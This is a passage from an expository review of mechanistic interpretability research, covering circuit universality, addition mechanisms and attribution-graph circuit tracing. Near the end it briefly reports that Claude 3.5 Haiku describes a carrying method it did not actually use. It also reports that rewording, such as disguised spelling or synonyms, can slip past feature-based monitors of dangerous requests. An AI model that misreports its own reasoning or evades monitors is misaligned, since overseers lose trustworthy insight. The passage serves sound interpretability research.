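A task may not have a single circuit, even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as the name task with three people instead of two. A circuit found on one variant often failed on another, and all three models tested had pairs of name-task variants where neither circuit worked on the other's sentences. Circuits that failed in both directions still had a median overlap (connections in both circuits divided by connections in either) of 0.45, compared with about 0.55 for the rest.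 Comparisons of circuits between models therefore need to use the same sentences, and overlap alone doesn't show whether one circuit could replace another.

Whether models appear to match can also depend on what researchers compare. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process code, argues that most research treats universality as a single yes-or-no question. It found that the ranking of programming languages by how much they share internally was consistent across the models, but the amount of sharing was not.

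### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

GPT-2 small has about 100 million parameters. To see whether the same methods work on a much larger model, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla as it answered multiple-choice exam questions. They asked how the model, once it has identified the right answer, produces the letter next to it, and didn't try to explain how it identifies the answer.

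Smaller models of the same family couldn't do this. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. The largest model scored 68% and 65%. The family therefore had no smaller version of this circuit whose explanation the researchers could have applied to the largest model.

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,200 components if each MLP layer counts as one. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. The researchers copied the outputs of all 45 components from one question into a run on another. The model then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question, so these components carry most of the information about which letter to choose.

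Some of the heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues investigated what determines which letter these heads attend to. Each head's queries and keys have many dimensions, but three were enough to preserve its behaviour on ordinary questions. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the correct one. One hypothesis was that the space represents position in a list, so a query would mean something like "the third item".

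They tested this by changing the prompt. Changing the punctuation between the answers had no significant effect. With random letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of what they should have. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did badly, and the heads didn't seem to contribute. So the heads represent position in a list to some extent, but also something specific to the letters A to D.

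The standard methods thus found the important components in a model several hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, but they didn't produce a description that predicts how those components behave on unfamiliar prompts. The models are still somewhat alike, since Chinchilla also has "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the right answer and pass it to the heads that copy the letter. Merullo and colleagues took the name "content gatherer" from these Chinchilla heads.

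### Later components can make up for a missing one

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They had expected the model to fail, but other heads, the backup name movers in the table, began to copy the name. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes ablations much harder to interpret.

The researchers suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards having substitutes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. In their examples, when they removed an attention layer while the model was recalling a fact, a later attention layer contributed more than usual, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lowered it less. For most prompts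 and layers, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done, even though removal can also disrupt later layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct logit. If removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, especially for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted the token better after they removed a helpful head.

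Part of the effect doesn't need any backup component. Before the logits are computed, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If S′ is the size after the ablation, the change in the logit, with no other repair, is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

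With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a stream that shrinks by about 2%, this gives 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the expected 0.5 loss has disappeared, although no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

A small drop in performance after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. If removing a type of head lowers performance in one model but not another, the second model may still use heads of that type but have better substitutes for them. Also measuring each head's direct effect on the output helps distinguish these cases, but it misses heads that work mainly through other heads. Removing a whole group of heads helps when the group includes the substitutes, but the backup name movers were outside the first group Wang and colleagues removed.

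### Matching neurons and features

The simplest test of strong universality is to compare single neurons across models. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. They ran the models on the same text and looked for neurons whose activations rose and fell together. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in all the other models. These neurons tended to have a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular word or letter.

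Two models can represent the same things even if few of their neurons match. Their layers can contain the same information along different directions, as with autoencoders trained from different seeds, and a search for closely matching neurons would then find none. But the low share of matches is evidence against being able to catalogue the neurons in one language model and find most of them again in another.

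Image models also have some neurons in common. Dravid and colleagues (2023) found units, which they called "Rosetta neurons", that responded to the same parts of images in networks with different architectures and tasks, including image generators and classifiers. This extends the original observation about curve detectors to more models, but again it concerns the units that match and provides little information about the rest.

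Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to compare features across models. Lan and colleagues (2024) paired autoencoder features from two language models by how similarly they activated on the same text. The two models have unrelated coordinate systems, so the researchers couldn't compare the features' directions directly. Instead, they tested whether features that lie close together in one model have counterparts that lie close together in the other. The arrangements were significantly more similar than expected by chance, mainly in the middle layers. This supports a version of strong universality in which models share the relations between features but not the coordinates. However, two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn many different features, so a feature may lack a counterpart because of the autoencoder rather than the model.

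Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. Most dictionary features in one architecture had a similar feature in the other. Mamba also had an analogue of the induction circuit, though it wrote information about a token into its summary one position late. The similar features are evidence about strong universality, while the induction circuit is evidence about the weak form. Mamba is a more demanding test of the weak form than another transformer would be, because it has no attention heads in which the mechanism could simply reappear.

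Attention patterns are easier to compare than activations because they have the same format in every transformer. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to fill in hidden parts of the attention patterns of StarCoder2, a family of code models. When a network trained on the 3- or 7-billion-parameter model was tested on the other, its error was only 5–10% higher. Moving to or from the 15-billion-parameter model raised the error by roughly 20–40%. The models evidently share many patterns, but heads with similar patterns may still move different information.

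### Are whole representations converging?

The boldest version of strong universality is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge towards a shared model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images.

Huh and colleagues mainly measure whether two models place the same items close together. They give a set of photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. An item's score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, so three in common gives 0.3. The average score between vision and language models rose as the language models got better, but only to about 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,000 items, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining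 gap to a perfect score of 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

In 2026 two groups questioned what such scores measure. Gröger and colleagues showed that common similarity measures rise with a model's width and depth even when the underlying similarity doesn't. When a model's representation space has more dimensions than there are items to compare, some measures report high similarity even between unrelated data. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to search for the best match, which raises the top score. To correct for these effects, the researchers shuffled the items in one model, which destroys any true correspondence, and checked how high the score still was. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

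Koepke and colleagues found that this agreement also depends on the size of the test, falling substantially when they went from about 1,000 items to millions. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may be the only other dogs, so two models can agree by grouping dogs together. In a collection with thousands of dogs, both models have to place the same dogs nearest to that photograph, and they mostly didn't.

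Sharing broad categories is a much weaker property than sharing features. Two models could both place dogs near dogs and still compute that grouping with quite different algorithms. The neighbour scores are therefore less useful than the name circuit for carrying an explanation from one model to another, even though they cover far more of what the models represent.

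## Addition, from one-layer transformers to Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers have studied addition in networks of almost every size, from one-layer transformers to a commercial language model. In the smallest networks, they can write nearly the whole computation as a formula, so addition is a good test of whether an exact result in a toy model helps explain a large one.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

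Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums start again from zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest, but after around 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

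The trained network places numbers around a circle. For a modulus p and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and adds two angles with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Going past a full turn leads back to the start of the circle, so the sum wraps around automatically. Each possible answer c then gets the score

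cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees (cosine −0.90, sine 0.43) and 5 is at 257.1 degrees (cosine −0.22, sine −0.97). The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum, which is the position of 1 on the circle. The scores are:

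| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 1.60 with two, because each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

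Scores of this form explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits severely hurt performance, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, each using a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3%. Few circuit analyses can replace most of the neurons with formulas.

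The formula also helped explain grokking. The researchers tracked how well the network did using only the five frequencies it ended up with, and found that the circuit had formed gradually, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

### Other algorithms for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They named the method above "Clock" and found that a network with constant attention weights used another, which they called "Pizza". Clock has to multiply its inputs together, and learned attention makes that easier. Pizza instead takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. The line from the centre of the circle through this midpoint has the angle w(a + b)/2, so the network only has to double it. An MLP layer can do this with absolute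 values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes Pizza less reliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, whose midpoint is near the centre. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. With k = 1, Clock scores the right answer at 1.00 each time, while Pizza scores it at 1.00, 0.62 and 0.22. The network compensates by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

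They then mixed learned and constant attention in different proportions. More learned attention favoured Clock, and wider networks needed a higher proportion of it before they switched to Clock. But many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, represented numbers in circles. The test for circles was strict and may have excluded some networks that used them partly, but the exact formula still describes only a minority of the networks trained on this task.

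How different Clock and Pizza are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons favours answers spaced about four apart. Other groups use other spacings, and the right answer is the one that all the groups favour. At a lower level, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by trying every input but didn't explain how the MLP layer performs it.

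Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis from modular addition to other mathematical groups, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. A network can represent each element a of a group by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The score for an answer c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Clock is a special case.

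Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in networks trained on each of the seven groups they tried. But a group has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks that differed only in their random seed learned different sets and different numbers of them. A researcher who knows the general algorithm therefore knows what to look for in a new network, but can't predict which sets it will use.

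### Ordinary addition in language models

The last digit of an ordinary sum wraps around every ten numbers, although the sum itself does not. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260, raising its accuracy to 99.7%. They then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, to see how each layer's contribution to the logits varied across possible answers.

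Among the short waves, which have periods of roughly 10 or less, the strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave of period 2 favours even numbers, a wave of period 10 favours numbers ending in 8, and long waves favour numbers around 108. Zhou and colleagues tested these roles by filtering out either the long waves or the short ones.

| Accuracy in % after removing | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
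|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short waves | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100, so it still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was wrong by less than 6.

The periodic structure came from pretraining on text. The vectors that several pretrained models use for numbers already contain it. GPT-2 XL didn't develop it when trained from scratch on addition alone, and reached only 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2 small reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it pretrained number vectors and kept them fixed during training. This is good evidence that periodic representations help a model learn addition, although most of the detailed results come from a model fine-tuned for the task.

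GPT-J and Phi-2 showed similar waves without fine-tuning when given four examples in the prompt. Researchers couldn't look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but all of these models' wrong answers were off by multiples of 10. That fits the same mechanism, but a person who forgets to carry a one makes the same kind of error.

### A helix of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models' accuracies were 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% respectively. The researchers modelled each number's representation as a straight line plus circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw, and they call the version with several circles a generalised helix.

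To test this in GPT-J, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a representation of the right one. Patching in the model's own activations raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 at the best layer, and patching in the helix fit raised it by 7.21, 86% as much. Using the circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and principal component analysis with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. On multiplying by 1.5, however, the helix had only 66% of the effect of the model's own activations and did worse than principal components, so the model probably has other number representations too.

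Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that all three models use a form of Clock. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, move the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLP layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn this into logits. Attention contributes less to the computation in GPT-J than in the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL.

Their main evidence is that a helix for a + b describes the last token's activations well, sometimes better than principal components with three times as many dimensions. But this is clearer evidence of what the model has computed than of how it computed it. The Pizza algorithm also ends with the sum on a circle, so finding the sum there doesn't show whether the model uses Clock or Pizza.

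### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They looked at addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, their circuits of attention heads and MLP layers had an average faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of its middle and late MLP layers were enough for the model to answer correctly.

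Many of these neurons follow narrow rules. One activates when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it adds a little to the logit of 158, as do other neurons with other rules. An automated procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the model combines many independent rules rather than using one procedure for every case.

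The 91% depends on what counts as a match. The researchers chose the rule types after looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as a match if the inputs that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. Matching neurons to rules this way makes them easier to describe, but it's a weaker test than replacing their activations with a formula, as Nanda and colleagues did in the one-layer network.

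### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. These graphs trace how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main paths. One combined approximate values of the two numbers into a sum of about 92. The other combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to give "ends in 5", which together with the approximate sum gives 95.

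Haiku also used the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 on a journal citation, where the year of publication could be worked out from the volume number. When asked how it had added the numbers, Haiku described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, but this wasn't the computation shown in the graph.

The split between rough size and last digit closely resembles what Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL with a quite different method. But the graph explains only one sum in detail, and the researchers built it from a replacement model, so it is less clear how much of Haiku's overall accuracy on addition comes from the two paths.

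### Do these accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so Fourier analysis will find a wave of period 10. A neuron for answers between 90 and 99 contributes to the longer waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that helices also describe the inputs to individual neurons in GPT-J, which is consistent with the rules being small parts of a periodic computation.

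The two groups still disagree about how regular the addition mechanism is. If one formula governs the neurons, it should predict what they do on sums nobody has examined, whereas a collection of separate rules could have gaps and exceptions that no formula predicts. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain their different conclusions. The reported figures don't resolve the disagreement either, because 86% of a patching effect, a faithfulness of 0.96 and 91% of neurons labelled measure different things.

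Periodic number representations have carried over best. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that they occur in all the language models it examined. The training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer affect whether a linear classifier can also separate the numbers. However, the periods in language models mostly match how people write numbers, while those in the one-layer network have no connection to decimal notation.

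The finding of a single clean algorithm has not carried over in the same way. The toy networks had only one task, and weight decay removed whatever didn't help with it, whereas a language model uses numbers for many purposes. *Assign and Add* (2026) partly supports this explanation. It studies a model trained on a task that combines modular addition with another step, and finds that the inputs to the neurons in the model's second MLP layer match the theoretical sum of two cosines almost perfectly. The formula can therefore still hold for a somewhat more complex task when the training centres on modular addition.

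*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama answers questions about months and days of the week using ordinary base-10 addition, even though modular addition would suit them naturally. Probes trained only on addition found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the model's activations on these questions, and changing the model's position on those circles changed its answers. Earlier work had found that changing positions on a seven-day circle also changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models might use both representations, perhaps at different layers. Changing each one separately on the same questions could show how much the answer depends on it.

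## Tracing circuits through whole language models

Researchers described InceptionV1's circuits by reading the weights, so their descriptions applied to every image. They had no comparable descriptions for whole language models, because path expansion can't be extended through the MLP layers.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced circuits through the MLP layers by replacing them with a more readable approximation. Their method produced the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

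### A substitute for the MLP layers

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If xₗ is the stream at layer l, the feature activations aₗ and the predicted MLP output ŷₗ are

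aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

Training adjusts the encoders E and decoders D to bring ŷₗ close to the real output while keeping few features active. The researchers trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers, produce shorter circuits. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and this is missing from the shorter graph. If the model works that way, the shorter graph misdescribes the mechanism.

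Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

The replacement model's output differs from the original's half the time, so an explanation of it would be of little use. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original model's run, and they add an error term at each layer and position equal to whatever the transcoder missed. These corrections guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models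 compute it in the same way.

### One edge, with numbers

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The input to a feature is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Each contribution is an edge in the attribution graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t, it is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

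where aₛ is the source's activation and w adds up all the direct routes from what s writes to what t reads.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". To see how an edge works, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and a feature in layer 1 fires on "Digital" with strength 2. Per unit of strength, the feature adds (0.3, 0.1) to the output of MLP layer 1 and (0.2, 0.1) to the output of MLP layer 2, for a total of (0.5, 0.2). In layer 3, an attention head at the last token attends to "Digital" with weight 0.8, and its OV matrix swaps the two coordinates. The last token therefore receives 0.8 × (0.2, 0.5) = (0.16, 0.40) per unit of strength.

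A "say D" feature in layer 3 reads the stream at the last token with the encoder vector (1, 2), so w = 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96. The edge from "Digital" is therefore 2 × 0.96 = 1.92. If the feature's threshold is 1 and its other inputs add up to 0.5, its total input is 2.42 and it fires. Without "Digital", its total input would be 0.5 and it would stay off.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore the signs, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and put these shares in a matrix A. The total influence over paths of every length is

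B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, if a feature supplies 50% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the answer's logit, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. They then group related features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

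The graph describes the local replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. The researchers change a group of features, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether other features and the output respond as predicted. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much less accurate over many layers.

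### Why each graph covers only one prompt

Attention patterns, error terms and active features change with the prompt, so each prompt needs its own graph. Ameisen and colleagues write that the field's long-term goal is to find circuits that hold for all inputs, and they acknowledge that their graphs fall short of it.

Each pair of features in the replacement model has a direct weight that stays the same across prompts. This weight is the dot product of what one feature writes and what the other reads. But many of the largest weights connect features that have no clear relation to each other. These are probably interference weights, which can look important even if the two features never fire together. The researchers filtered them by favoring pairs that are often active together. This made the connections easier to interpret, but it misses cases where one feature regularly keeps another from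 firing. The fixed weights also leave out the information that attention moves between positions.

The researchers had more success with small addition problems, where most connections made sense once they restricted the analysis to features active on those problems. This is closer to reading InceptionV1's weights, but only for a narrow task whose inputs they could list in full.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

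*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which also contains the addition case, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The researchers then inhibited groups of features in the original model:

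- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this answer, so the swap is the best evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step. The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came from that step and how much from the memorised link.

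The agreement between graph and intervention is also partly built into the method. The method holds activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so some direct effects in those layers must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, because holding those activations fixed doesn't guarantee that the output changes will match the graph.

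### A check against a known circuit

Nobody knows the right graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku in advance. The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a task in GPT-2 small whose mechanism researchers already knew much about. The model can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

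Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. On the prompt the researchers studied, the most influential features were recognisably about larger numbers. One fired just before the largest number in a sequence, whether the numbers were years, prices or percentages. They also unexpectedly found features for whether a number is odd or even.

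But with other starting years, the features didn't behave like the neurons. The top feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and promoted answers from about 10 to 30.

Many features of this second kind, each covering a short range, could together perform the comparison. The transcoder would then have split one mechanism into many pieces. The transcoder may instead have reached similar answers by a different method. A graph for 1711 can't distinguish these explanations, because a feature that always favours large numbers looks correct on that prompt. Goodfire discovered the difference only by testing the selected features on about 100 starting years, which suggests that a mechanism found on one prompt needs a similar test before anyone calls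 it general.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate reflects their experience with prompts they chose, so it doesn't measure how much of Claude 3.5 Haiku anyone understands. The cases they published are successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

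Reconstruction error is one reason these graphs are incomplete. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised error of about 22%. The missing part appears in a graph as error nodes, which influence later features but have no inputs, so researchers can't trace them back further. In one example, the model refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

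The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Grouping features by hand avoids this problem on a single prompt, but makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

Graphs normally show only active features, but inactive ones can matter too. In Haiku, features for familiar people and topics suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model invented an answer may require knowing why a "can't answer" feature stayed off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

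Attention is perhaps the most serious omission, because the method records where each head attended but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the heads found it. The 2021 derivation had explained this step, so the newer method explains less about induction than the older work did.

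### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the missing step. If sparse autoencoders describe the stream at the attending position as features dᵢ with strengths fᵢ, and at an earlier position as features dⱼ with strengths gⱼ, the main part of a head's attention score is

Σᵢⱼ fᵢgⱼ(dᵢᵀQᵀKdⱼ)

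The rest comes from bias and reconstruction error. Each pair of features contributes separately to the score. If the two features have strengths 2 and 3 and the pair's value in the matrix is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.

The researchers also needed to know which heads produced each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they inserted autoencoder features at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, which lets them calculate each head's share of it. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, no longer are.

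In the Aunt Sally example, Kamath and colleagues found both stages of the induction circuit, but neither was as simple as in the two-layer models. In the first stage, heads copied the information that the previous token was "Aunt" to "Sally". Their attention scores came mainly from first-name features on "Sally" matching features on "Aunt" for a title before a name. In the second stage, heads at the final "Aunt" attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead.

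Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses the original 2021 matching rule, alongside matching by meaning. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends in "Aunt Mary", the token "Mary" matches a feature that means "token after Mary", as the derivation describes. The match between aunt-or-uncle features contributes separately.

In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, heads attended to tokens carrying a "correct answer" feature, more strongly when the context required a choice. Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads might select the letter in a similar way, although this evidence comes from a different model.

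The method still doesn't fully explain an attention pattern. Softmax normalises scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored low. The researchers had to look for such cases manually and had not yet analysed the role of position. In 2026, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still described the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. It splits the space shared by queries and keys into smaller, interpretable parts. Anthropic has also built an interactive tool for inspecting heads, which Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe in *HeadVis*.

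### What anyone can prove about a substitute

All these graphs rely on a trained approximation of the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked how far such approximations can go wrong when someone rewords the input. They examined sparse autoencoders in five open model families and transcoders in four of them.

They first compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. For Gemma 2 2B's transcoders, this overlap averaged 0.57 across layers (about 15 shared features) when one word was replaced with a synonym, and 0.31 (about 9) when a language model rephrased the sentence. Someone who monitors a model by reading its top features could therefore miss a dangerous request after a harmless-looking change of words. In one example, the features for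 a sentence about culturing a pathogen come to describe workplace culture.

However, these changes could be correct if the model itself processes the two sentences differently. Ladner and Althoff therefore also compared each substitute with the part of the model it imitates. For each layer, they defined a region containing the activations from many rewordings and everything in between, then searched that region for the largest error in any coordinate. An attack finds an actual error, which sets a lower limit on the largest one, and a formal verifier sets an upper limit by proving that no error in the region exceeds it. If the attack finds an error of 0.8 and the verifier proves that none exceeds 1.1, the largest error is between 0.8 and 1.1.

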